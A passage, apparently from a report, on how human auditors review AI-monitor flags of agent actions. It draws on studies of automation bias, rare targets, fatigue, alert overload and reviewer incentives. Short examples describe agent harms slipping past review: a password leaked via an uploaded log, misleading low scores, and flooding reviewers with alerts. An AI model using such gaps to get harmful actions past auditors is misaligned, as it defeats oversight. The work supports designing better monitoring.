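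Professionals who can examine the evidence may not match their response rate to the alarm's precision. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) added an AI to the usual two human readers of each mammogram. The AI sent another 861 cases to the consensus meeting, where specialists decide whom to call back for further tests. The specialists recalled 17% of these cases (149 women), although only about 1.2% (ten) led to a cancer diagnosis, a precision close to that of the example queue. Matching seems most likely when people have little information besides the alarm, or too little time to examine the evidence.

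### What wrong advice does

Researchers divide automation bias errors into two kinds, as Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) explain in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*. An omission error is missing something the machine did not flag. A commission error is giving up a correct judgement because of a wrong machine cue.

Experiments with mammograms show how omission errors arise when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes earlier work in which Kunar and colleagues trained people with no medical background to look for cancers. Software marked suspicious areas with boxes, and people found more cancers when a box was in the right place. When the software put the box in the wrong place or didn't draw one, people missed far more cancers than they did without any cues. Kunar and colleagues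 proposed that people had come to depend on the cues instead of their own judgement. A related study, in which people searched for a letter T, found that wrong cues harmed performance more when targets were rare.

Kunar's 2022 experiments show why people come to depend on the software's cues. Each condition had 1,000 mammograms, 100 of which contained a cancer. The software put a box on 60 of the cancers, put a box in the wrong place on 20 other cancerous images and left the remaining 20 without a box. It also boxed 225 of the 900 healthy images. An image without a box therefore had a 2.9% chance of containing a cancer, compared with 10% overall, so it made sense to be less suspicious of it. But a cancer without a box is as dangerous as any other, and someone who stops looking early will miss it even if it is obvious.

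Eye-tracking suggests that people look less where the machine has marked nothing. Radiologists with AI support spent more time looking at the areas the AI marked and less at the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* (2025). Their accuracy improved overall, so looking less at unmarked areas can be worthwhile when the marks are good.

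*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) tested wrong advice more directly. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, first without AI and then with three supposedly different AI programs. Half of the X-rays showed lung cancer. The researchers had made up the AI results, which were wrong for 12 X-rays. On the four cancers that the AI labelled "normal", the radiologists' miss rate rose from 2.7% without AI to between 20.7% and 33.0% with it, depending on how the researchers presented the AI results and whether they said the results would be kept on file. On the eight healthy X-rays that the AI labelled "abnormal", the false-alarm rate rose from 51.4% to between 80.5% and 86.0%.

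The researchers analysed results from only five radiologists, because a sixth had realised the cover story was false. With four wrongly cleared cancers, each miss rate is based on just 20 readings. The direction of the effect is still credible, partly because an older study with different readers found a similar one. In that study, when software had failed to mark a cancer, 21% of readers who used it reported the cancer, compared with 46% of readers without it.

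It is less clear that the radiologists trusted the AI too much. The AI labelled 41 X-rays normal and was right about 37, so a "normal" label lowered the chance of cancer from 50% to about 10%. An ideal reader with a d' between 1.5 and 2 would raise c by 1.1 to 1.5 after such a label, and the rise in misses matches a shift of about that size. Anyone who makes sensible use of imperfect advice will do worse on the cases where it is wrong. Researchers also have to count the cases where the advice was right to find out whether it does more harm than good. Bernstein and colleagues found that correct AI results made radiologists more accurate.

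The best-known experiment on machine ratings is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, and showed them suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the AI was right | Rated correctly when the AI was wrong |
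|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps probably overstate what would happen in a clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) points out that the AI was simulated and that the ten correct suggestions served to establish its credibility. The figures also compare different mammograms, so some of the gap could arise because the wrongly rated ones were harder. Readers in a Milan study followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases, AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* reported in July 2026.

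Experience seems to protect people from false machine marks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), inexperienced readers rated 63% of certain normal scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% when the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers gave that rating 63% of the time in both conditions. But the study had only nine readers, and skill doesn't reliably protect people when the software misses something. Roy and colleagues cite an older mammography study in which software cues lowered the hit rate of the six most discriminating readers by 14.5 percentage points and raised that of the least discriminating by 1.6. Even an organisation's best auditors may therefore be misled by the monitor's mistakes.

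### Rarity and AI support in the same study

Auditors deal with rare problems and machine advice at the same time, and few studies have looked at both. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used mammograms of 758 women from a Swedish hospital's screening programme, half of whom turned out to have cancer within two years. Three radiologists shared the reading of every case twice, first without AI and at least six weeks later with it. The researchers compared the results with the decisions the hospital's radiologists had made about the same mammograms in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare.

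In the table, a hit means at least one of the two readers flagged a cancer. The last two columns come from the earlier formulas.

| Who read the mammograms | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original radiologists, cancers rare | 64% | 4.5% | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| Study radiologists without AI, half cancers | 84% | 33% | 1.4 | −0.28 |
| Study radiologists with AI, half cancers | 78% | 15% | 1.8 | 0.13 |
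| AI alone | 69% | 4.0% | 2.2 | 0.63 |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think that the study radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was and became readier to flag it. The criterion did move in that direction, but d' also fell from 2.0 to 1.4. The meta-analysis of search experiments found that prevalence has no reliable effect on d', so something else must have made the task harder. The study radiologists didn't have a woman's earlier mammograms, or the biopsy history and reported symptoms that the original radiologists could consult. Without older images, a reader can't tell that a suspicious-looking patch has been there unchanged for years, which would add false alarms.

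The study radiologists were also different people, and no patient's treatment depended on their answers. So we can't attribute all of the 0.95 difference in c between the original screening and the unaided study to prevalence. The study also didn't test AI support with rare cancers, the combination closest to an auditor's work.

The comparison with and without AI is cleaner because the same radiologists read the same images. With AI, their hit rate fell from 84% to 78%, and their specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly left unflagged, rose from 67% to 85%. The researchers had set the AI's threshold to match the specificity of an average radiologist in ordinary screening, and the study radiologists' criterion moved nearly halfway towards the AI's threshold. However, the AI session always came second, so practice or memory of the images may have contributed.

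With AI support, radiologists across the two reader positions changed 168 verdicts from positive to negative and only six the other way. About two-thirds of the 168 changes were correct. Nearly all of the 168 involved images that the radiologist had rated 3 on a five-point scale, and radiologists seldom changed a rating of 4 or 5. People seem to defer to a machine mainly when their own evidence is weak. For an auditor, weak evidence would be a record that looks odd but has no clear sign of harm.

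Whether this influence is good depends on prevalence. With AI, the radiologists flagged 23 fewer cancers and 69 fewer healthy women, so they avoided three false alarms for each additional cancer they missed. In the example queue, where harmless flags outnumber harmful ones 111 to 1, the same change in rates would avoid about 333 false alarms for each additional harmful flag missed. That would be worthwhile if a miss were 111 times as bad as a false alarm, but not if it were 500 times as bad.

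Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish this pull towards the machine's threshold from automation bias that adds mistakes of every kind. An organisation could use the pull deliberately to make its auditors more consistent, provided someone has chosen the monitor's threshold with that in mind.

### When people overrule a machine

Professionals often overrule machines rightly, although the experiments on wrong advice suggest that people defer to them too easily. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (2025), which tested the AI on children with a bone disease that makes fractures harder to judge, most of the radiologists contradicted the AI on 86 occasions and were right on 76. The count covers only cases where at least five radiologists agreed against the AI, which filters out individual mistakes, so a single auditor should expect to be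 right less often.

The largest test comes from breast screening in England. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, used the records of 45,602 women to test what would happen if Google's mammography AI replaced the second human reader. A pair of specialists, who could see the AI's marks, made the final decision when the two readers disagreed and, at one of the two centres, also when they agreed to recall a woman. This step, called arbitration, is much like auditing flags, since about 93% of the cases that reached the specialists had no cancer.

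The specialists correctly overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false recalls, or 74%. They also overruled 93 correct recalls. Of these, 13 were cancers that the original screening had found. The other 80 were cancers that it had missed and that doctors diagnosed between screening rounds or at the next round, so the AI might have caught them years earlier. The hit rates that Warren and colleagues report imply that the AI had recalled about 105 of these missed cancers, so the specialists overruled roughly three-quarters of them. They overruled the false recalls about as often, which means they could hardly tell the two apart.

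This removed most of the expected benefit. In a simulation with the same AI, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) found that replacing the second reader with it would raise cancer detection by 17.7%. When real people arbitrated, detection was 7.8 per 1,000 women with AI and 7.6 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI still saved a great deal of reading time without making screening measurably worse.

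The specialists had reasons for wrongly dismissing these cases. In 36 of the 84 cases where researchers knew the cancer's position, the AI had marked only the wrong place, so anyone who checked the mark would have found healthy tissue. In another 20, it had marked both the cancer and harmless places. Three-quarters of the 93 cases had earlier mammograms, which the specialists could use for comparison but the AI could not. Some of these cancers may also have been nearly impossible to see at the time.

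Even so, the specialists avoided only about 25 false recalls for each cancer they dismissed. The radiologists in the earlier clinic study acted as if a missed cancer were roughly 80 times as bad as an unnecessary follow-up. By that standard, recalling all of these women would have been better than dismissing them all, if the follow-up had found the cancers. It is doubtful that follow-up would have found them where the AI had marked the wrong place.

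In a smaller study, reviewers dismissed a much smaller share of true flags. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, had four radiologists review mammograms that a first reader, either an AI or another radiologist, had marked. Across both kinds of first reader, the reviewers dismissed 13 of 316 correct positive readings (4%) and 193 of 394 false ones (49%). Nearly half of the positive readings were correct, compared with a small minority in the English arbitration, so the difference is consistent with the idea that reviewers comply less when precision is lower. However, the cancers in this study were also easier to identify, because screening had already detected them.

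When the first reader was wrong, the reviewer's odds of reaching the right verdict were about twice as high if that reader was the AI. Sossavi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that reviewers scrutinize machines more closely. The AI's mistakes may instead have been easier to spot. For example, reviewers rejected 63% of its marks on large harmless calcium deposits but only 21% on harmless masses. Still, reviewers corrected 19.1% of errors when they were told who the first reader was and 13.6% when they weren't, which suggests that knowing the source does matter.

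All 13 correct readings that reviewers dismissed came from the AI. Reviewers knew the source in seven of these cases and not in the other six, so distrust of the AI label is unlikely to be the main cause. In a Swedish trial, consensus panels recalled a smaller share of the women flagged by AI than of those flagged by radiologists. The investigators, quoted in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, note that this may be because the women flagged by AI had less obvious signs of cancer, rather than because the panels mistrusted the AI. Older experiments on the source of advice also had mixed results. Roy and colleagues cite one in which wrong advice did the same damage whether people thought it came from an AI or a human expert, and another in which people penalised machines more heavily than humans for the same error rate.

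Reviewers who overrule an AI can also find fewer targets than the AI would alone. In *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* (2026), radiologists who could consult an AI found 90.0% of fractures, while the AI alone found 93.5%. The radiologists missed 57 fractures that the AI had found and found 37 that it had missed. But they raised fewer false alarms, so their overall accuracy was only slightly below the AI's.

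### Dismissing a true flag because most are false

The evidence on arbitration suggests that auditors are most likely to dismiss a true flag when the signs of harm are subtle and the monitor points to the wrong step. Suppose an agent copies a password into a log file and, ten steps later, uploads the log to a public site. If the monitor highlights the upload, the auditor may open it, see what looks like an ordinary log file and dismiss the flag, even though the monitor was right about the session.

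Reviewers may also wrongly dismiss flags that resemble a familiar kind of false alarm. After the English study, 12 of the 21 specialists who answered a survey said that the AI was unreliable because it marked too many calcium deposits. Similarly, an auditor might learn that the monitor flags every deletion of a temporary folder. Knowing this lowers the auditor's workload, but it could lead them to dismiss a flag when an agent deletes a folder that only looks temporary from its name. Auditors with little time per flag are likely to generalise most, since they can recognise the type of flag faster than they can check the details.

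Matching would produce much larger losses. An organisation can check for matching by comparing the share of flags that auditors confirm with the precision of the queue. At a cost ratio of 111, the ideal auditor confirms about 18 flags for every harmful flag in the queue. If auditors confirm only about as many flags as past investigations suggest are harmful, they are probably confirming too few, unless they are extremely good at telling harmful flags from harmless ones.

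### Deferring to a low score

Many monitors could attach a score to each flag, and a low score can have the opposite effect to the flag itself. The best evidence comes from *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026). Ten breast-screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, their median hit rate fell from 71% to 39%. They also moved their eyes to new places slightly less often. The researchers had deliberately included many AI misses, so 14 of the 20 cases that the AI classed as negative were cancers. Readers who relied on the AI, as they reasonably might in a clinic, therefore did especially badly.

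For healthy women whom the AI had wrongly marked as suspicious, the readers' specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. It should have fallen if readers simply complied with the marks. A likely reason for the rise is that each mark carried a score out of 100, and the AI displayed marks with scores as low as 10. Readers seem to have taken the low scores as reassurance. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy woman whose images had two marks scored at 35% and one at 10%. Six of the ten readers would have recalled her without AI, but only two with it.

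They were right about that woman, and an auditor who treats a low score the same way will usually be right too. Suppose the example monitor gives low scores to 80% of its harmless flags and 30% of its harmful ones. The low-scored part of the queue then holds 27 harmful flags among 8,026, or one in 297. At a cost ratio of 111, an auditor with a d' of 2 has four broad options for these flags:

| How the auditor treats low-scored flags | c | Harmful flags caught (of 27) | False alarms | Total cost, in units of one false alarm |
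|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the score | 0 | 23 | 1,270 | 1,750 |
| Gives the score its proper weight | 0.49 | 19 | 540 | 1,460 |
| Defers too much | 0.83 | 15 | 270 | 1,570 |
| Dismisses them all unread | – | 0 | 0 | 3,000 |

The third row assumes a shift as large as the one implied by the fall from 71% to 39%. Even that much deference does less harm than ignoring an accurate score. The serious loss comes from skipping low-scored flags entirely, which is tempting because they make up four-fifths of the queue.

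Deference does more damage if the score is wrong for a whole type of harm. A monitor might give low scores to leaks through a new tool because it has no examples of them. An auditor who raised c to 0.83 for those flags would catch 57% of the leaks, compared with 84% if they ignored the score. The auditor would also be unlikely to notice the problem, because nobody investigates dismissed flags.

Auditors may also confuse severity with likelihood. The examples so far treat a score as a measure of how likely harm is, but a severity score measures how bad the harm would be. In the cost rule, severity changes how much a miss matters, not the odds that the action is harmful. If a monitor correctly rates an action as a tenth as harmful as usual, an auditor with a d' of 2 should raise c by 1.15. If they also take the low rating to mean that the action is probably innocent, they count the same score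 twice and dismiss too many flags. Separate scores for likelihood and severity would make this mistake easier to avoid.

Distrust of flags and trust in low scores can also combine. Suppose false alarms have raised an auditor's criterion to 0.5 throughout the queue, and a low score raises it by another 0.83. The auditor would then catch only 37% of the low-scored harmful flags, or 10 of the 27. Asking auditors to be more sceptical of the monitor could make this worse unless they doubt its low scores as much as its flags.

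## Reviewing agents' work under load

Checking an agent's work is difficult, so auditors can miss harm even when it is common and no monitor has influenced them. When the queue is long, auditors may also never read some flags and may read the rest less carefully. Few studies have measured either problem for agents' work, so much of the evidence on tiredness and overload comes from hospitals and radar rooms.

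### Hidden defects in an agent's code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's first version was correct in two tasks, had an obvious defect that an automatic check caught in two others, and had a hidden defect that the check missed in the last two. Participants were warned in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions. Before handing in the work, they could read the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent.

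In the first round of three tasks, participants fixed 10 of 36 hidden defects. After seeing their results, they fixed 18 of 35 in the second round. In 34 of the 43 failures across both rounds, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. An organisation that sought a second opinion only on low-confidence verdicts would have missed about four-fifths of these failures.

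Two-thirds of the tasks contained a defect, as did half of those that passed the automatic check, so rarity can't explain these misses. Participants may still have expected correct code, because that is what they usually get from agents. In interviews before the experiment, one regular user of AI said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." This expectation would help explain why participants did better after seeing their first results, though they had also had more practice by then.

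Most participants did try to check the code. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far they got in each of the 71 tasks with a hidden defect:

| Stage reached | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

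Participants fixed two more defects without going through all of these stages. In one task, the code ignored refunds that it should have subtracted from a customer's total. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, and testing a cancelled charge would not. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should then be zero.

In 34 of the failures, participants never produced evidence of the defect. In five they misread the evidence, and in four they recognised the defect but could not fix it. The most common failure resembles a searcher giving up before reaching the target. A more lenient criterion would have helped these participants little, because they had seen nothing that pointed to a defect. Similarly, telling auditors to work out what evidence would show that an action was harmful, and then to look for it, may help more than telling them to be more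 suspicious.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone into repairing it. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and the six beginners fixed 17%, but both groups were small. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The overall success rate depends heavily on the choice of defects, because participants caught the easiest one 75% of the time and the hardest 8%.

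A visible failure may have put people on guard for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after an obvious one, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and fading alertness alone doesn't explain it well. Participants who had not yet met the obvious defect in that round fixed about 39% of the hidden ones, so people whose alertness had worn off should have fixed a similar share. Chance probably accounts for some of the gap, though the gap remained after adjusting for each task's difficulty. If the effect is real, it matters for auditors, because nearly every flag in their queue follows a harmless one.

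### A model of a tiring reviewer

Dissanayake and colleagues gave people only six tasks. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models what might happen over a much longer series. In this model, reliability is the chance that a reviewer stops a dangerous action that reaches them. For review number n,

reliability = max[0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)],

where C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews they can do before fatigue sets in. With C at 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. Reliability then falls by 0.02 with each review. It is 0.6 at the 45th and reaches its floor of 0.2 at the 65th.

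Turan applied the model to 125 actions by coding agents, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. An automated monitor scored each action, and those above a threshold went to the simulated reviewer. If the monitor flags too little, dangerous actions run without review, and if it flags too much, the reviewer is worn out when they arrive. Turan looked for the share of flagged actions that let the least danger through:

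| Capacity (C) | Best share of actions to flag | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed the fatigue slope of 0.02 and the floor of 0.2 rather than deriving them from data on people, and any reviewer who tires steeply enough would produce the same pattern. In the model, the reviewer also starts out perfect and takes no breaks. About two-thirds of the 125 actions were dangerous by Turan's own labels, so the best shares in the table can't guide a real monitor.

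The result also depends on the order of the queue, because extra flags do damage only when they push harmful actions further back. Suppose a strict monitor sends an auditor 65 flags a day, five of them harmful, and a looser one sends 240, six of them harmful. With C at 25 and the harmful flags spread evenly, the auditor catches 3.7 a day from the strict monitor and only 2.1 from the looser one. If the looser monitor's queue instead starts with the strict monitor's 65 flags and puts the other 175 at the end, the auditor catches 3.9. Under Turan's assumptions, flagging more never lets more harm through if the auditor reads the most suspicious flags first. Reading in that order is easier with stored records than with actions waiting for approval.

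Someone who wants a harmful action approved could also exploit a high volume of alerts.

### Disagreement about risk

Turan also tested whether reviewers agree on which actions are risky, using three AI personas, which were language models prompted to act as a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer. Each persona labelled the 125 actions as safe, in need of approval or to be blocked. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic persona called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. Because Turan prompted the personas to have different attitudes to risk, the 0.52 may mostly reflect those differences, and it is weak evidence of how often human auditors would disagree.

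*Cry Wolf* reports a computer security experiment in which 51 people judged alerts about users who had logged in from two distant cities within a short time. Although participants had a written guide on how to weigh the evidence, no more than about 60% gave the right answer on the hardest quarter of the alerts. In one group, 84% of the participants misjudged the same alert, so agreement among reviewers doesn't guarantee that they are right.

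### Unread flags and misread flags

If flags arrive faster than auditors can read them, some will go unread. The share of harmful flags that the auditor catches is then a product:

share caught = coverage × judgement,

where coverage is the share of harmful flags that somebody reads, and judgement is the share of those that the reader recognises.

Arslan (2026), in *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias*, measured the two separately in a simulation where AI agents assigned scarce hospital beds to pairs of patients who differed only in one irrelevant detail, such as nationality or religion. A decision counted as biased if the patients in a pair got different outcomes. Other AI agents audited the decisions, with no limit on reviews in some runs and a limit of one per turn in others.

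| Audit queue | Coverage | Judgement | Biased decisions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 81.6% | 81.6% |
| One review per turn, oldest first | 65.6% | 85.7% | 56.2% |
| One review per turn, riskiest first | 91.7% | about 86% | 79.2% |

The overloaded auditor reviewed fewer cases but judged them about as well. Putting the riskiest decisions first restored most of the lost coverage. The gain in coverage was statistically significant, but the gain in the share of biased decisions caught was not, because there were few such decisions.

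Load could hardly have impaired the auditors' judgment in Arslan's simulation, because each review was a separate request to the model and a backlog could not cause fatigue or haste. People can respond to a backlog by spending less time on each case. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites a study of patent examiners who had less time per application after being promoted. They searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

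Naito expresses the limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L is the time a proper review of one item takes, and C is here the reviewers' total time. At two minutes a flag, the example queue needs 336 hours. An organisation with 168 hours can leave half the flags unread or spend one minute on each. Rushed reviews are harder to notice than unread flags because they leave no backlog.

Hiring more reviewers helps only temporarily if the load keeps growing. Naito calculates that when the load grows by 30% a year, doubling capacity delays the overload by 2.6 years. If the load doubled every year, the delay would be one year. Naito is writing about patent offices and journals, which can't control how much outsiders submit. But an organisation that runs its own agents can limit how many actions they take or adjust the monitor's threshold so that it flags fewer of them.

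### Long sessions

Psychologists began to study lapses of attention after British radar observers in the Second World War missed more submarines the longer they watched. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes how Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in a laboratory. People watched a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and their detection rate fell by about 10% within half an hour, then more slowly over the next hour and a half. Many later experiments found a similar decline, called the vigilance decrement.

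In many of these experiments, false alarms fell as well, so people had become stricter rather than less able to recognise a signal, possibly because they learned during the session how rare signals were. Sensitivity seems to fall mainly in very demanding tasks, where signals are hard to distinguish, events come quickly or people have to rely on memory. This is a concern for auditors, who often have to remember what a user agreed to many steps earlier. Unlike Mackworth's brief signal, however, a flag stays on the screen until the auditor has finished with it.

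In the largest study of real work, *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) analysed how 360 specialists in England read the mammograms of more than a million women. About 1% of the women had cancer, close to the 0.89% flag precision in the example queue. The specialists found cancers at about the same rate through as many as 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more. Over those cases, the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, and their average time per case fell from 74 to 55 seconds.

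Turan's model with C at 25 clearly doesn't describe these specialists, since a reviewer who followed it would catch only one cancer in five from the 65th case on. The specialists did become stricter, but their starting threshold was so lenient that a small shift removed mainly false alarms. A Norwegian study of 610,104 women found a similar change. Over the first 100 cases, unnecessary recalls fell by 19% and detected cancers by only 5%.

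The fall in the English recall rate corresponds to a rise in c of roughly 0.2. For an auditor with a d' of 2 who starts at the ideal c of 0, that would lower the hit rate from 84% to 79% and remove more than 400 false alarms from the example queue. At a cost ratio of 111, the total cost would be only about 3% above the minimum. The same shift would do more harm if the auditor were already too strict.

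By contrast, the testers in Anthropic's coding study refused far fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on, but the prompts interrupted their work and they had little at stake. The mammogram readers were doing their main job, chose their own pace and breaks, and knew that a missed cancer could be fatal. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think the readers may have performed so consistently because they controlled their timing and were motivated to help patients. A study of baggage screeners is consistent with this explanation. Screeners who could work for up to an hour and choose when to stop found as many simulated threats as those limited to 20 minutes, and detection declined only when the images came quickly.

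Auditors with a dedicated queue would probably be more like the mammogram readers, and developers who approve prompts while they code would probably be more like the testers. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating the people who oversee agents to protect their attention. Auditors who work at their own pace may not need fixed rotations, but breaks could still help those who grow too strict during a session. The mammogram readers' recall rate rose again after a break, and rose most after a night away, so these auditors might likewise start their next session with a more lenient threshold.

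### Too many alerts

Clinicians dismiss most of the automatic reminders and warnings they receive in patient records. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied 112 primary-care clinicians who had received about 1.3 million reminders (for example, to offer a vaccine) and 326,000 drug warnings. A typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

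Ancker and colleagues compared two explanations for why clinicians do not accept alerts. If clinicians were overloaded, those who received more alerts at once, or more uninformative ones, should accept fewer. If they had become used to an alert, acceptance should fall in the months after its introduction. The results favoured overload. Each additional reminder per appointment was associated with a 30% lower chance that a clinician accepted any given one, so two extra reminders would roughly halve it. The chance was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, although the study cites another in which doctors' response rate to one type of alert fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

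The total number of patients or appointments made no difference, so a clinician's overall workload seemed to matter less than the number of reminders in one appointment. For auditors, this suggests that twenty flags on one session might be harder to handle than twenty spread over a day, particularly if several concern the same action.

These comparisons are between clinicians, so differences in their patients or habits may explain part of the pattern. Clinicians who received more drug warnings accepted more reminders, which a simple overload account would not predict. Ancker and colleagues also didn't assess which reminders clinicians should have accepted. Ignoring a repeated alert that adds no information is often sensible, and the harm comes from dismissing useful alerts along with it.

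Timing also matters. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a hospital clinician described opening a patient's chart for one purpose and getting an alert about updating resuscitation plans, which was not a priority then. Such alerts tended to be dismissed quickly. Developers may well do the same with a permission prompt that appears while they are working on something else.

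Security analysts face many false alarms, but *Cry Wolf* found no obvious effect of their frequency on accuracy. One group judged 50 alerts, half of them false, and another judged 50 alerts, 86% of them false. On average, the first group classified 75% of alerts correctly and the second 76%. These averages could hide a large change in the hit rate, because most alerts in the second group were false. Dismissing every alert in that group would have been correct 86% of the time, ten points above the participants' average. The sessions were also far too short to test overload, with a median of about 16 minutes, and had no time limit.

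### The cost of keeping people alert

Auditors might also read less carefully because careful reading brings them no benefit. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, published by Wharton, summarises an argument by Wharton researchers Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon. When an AI seldom makes mistakes, a supervisor checking its work nearly always finds nothing, so the pay needed to keep the supervisor checking rises as the AI improves. Organisations may respond by delaying the better AI, by accepting its occasional failures without review, or by choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

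Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a general version. A simplified case shows the reason. Suppose the AI is wrong with probability p, a proper check always finds the error, and a check costs the reviewer k in effort. The organisation can't observe effort, so it pays a reward R for every correct result. A reviewer who accepts everything unread is right with probability 1 − p, and checking raises that to 1. Checking therefore pays only when

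R × p > k, or R > k/p.

If a reviewer values the two minutes a check takes at $1, the reward for a correct result must exceed $10 when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, $100 at 1% and $1,000 at 0.1%. The organisation pays this reward for almost every item, although the reviewer's time is still worth only $1. Yin and colleagues show that more complicated pay rules can't remove the problem as long as pay depends only on whether results are correct. The required pay grows without limit as the AI's error rate, p, approaches zero, at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/p if the reviewer is indifferent to risk.

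In the example queue, dismissing every flag unread is 99.1% accurate, so a flawless auditor would need a reward of more than $112 per correct verdict to make reading worthwhile. At that rate, the auditor would be paid about $1.1 million for about $10,000 worth of reading. An auditor with a d' of 2 who maximises accuracy gets only about four more verdicts right than someone who dismisses everything, and would need roughly $2,600 per correct verdict.

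Better AI can weaken or strengthen auditors' incentive to read flags. More reliable agents make harm rarer, which lowers flag precision and weakens the incentive. A monitor with fewer false alarms raises precision and strengthens the incentive, at least until most flags are true. Beyond that point, auditors could be right most of the time by confirming every flag without reading it, so the incentive would weaken again.

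The cost grows so fast because the scheme rewards correct dismissals, which need no effort. An organisation that investigates confirmed flags could instead pay auditors according to what the investigations find. In the example queue, with a cost ratio of 111, it might pay about $164 for each harmful flag an auditor confirms and deduct about $1.50 for each false alarm. An auditor with a d' of 2 would then earn just enough to make reading worthwhile and would earn the most by using the ideal criterion. The total cost would be about $10,000. But auditors would see only about two harmful flags in a full day, so their pay would vary a lot with luck, and people who dislike that uncertainty would want more money.

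Incentives can also backfire if people learn to exploit them. In an image-classification experiment with 180 participants, *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that static incentives encouraged strategic behaviour that defeated their purpose, while dynamic incentives reduced over-reliance on AI advice and improved joint results.

The argument rests on the assumption that reviewers work only for the reward, but the English mammogram readers are a counterexample. They kept finding cancers through long sessions in which about 99% of the women were healthy. Professional duty, perhaps combined with training and regular quality checks, seems to have been enough. Auditors of agent flags may feel less duty because they never meet the people a missed flag would hurt and may not hear about the damage.

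Bastani and Cachon also suggest using AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people know where checking is worthwhile. If 10% of flags about outgoing data were true but only 0.1% of flags about temporary files were, an auditor would be a hundred times as likely to find harm in a flag about outgoing data. Mixing both types in one unlabelled queue would hide that difference and give the auditor less reason to read any flag closely.

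## Planted cases and random checks

An auditor in the example queue finds harm in fewer than one flag in a hundred and hardly ever hears about the harmful flags they dismissed. Planted cases, which are test items with known answers added to the auditor's normal queue, can change both. They increase the share of harmful cases the auditor sees, which should make the auditor readier to confirm flags, and they reveal misses. But planted cases provide no information about the actions the monitor never flagged, so someone also has to read a sample of those.

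### Bursts of frequent targets

Most remedies for the low-prevalence effect have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several failed ones, including making people wait before they answer, splitting the display in two, and using an eye tracker to show people where they haven't looked. Asking people to pick the item most like the target did remove the effect, but it returned when they also had to say whether that item was a target.

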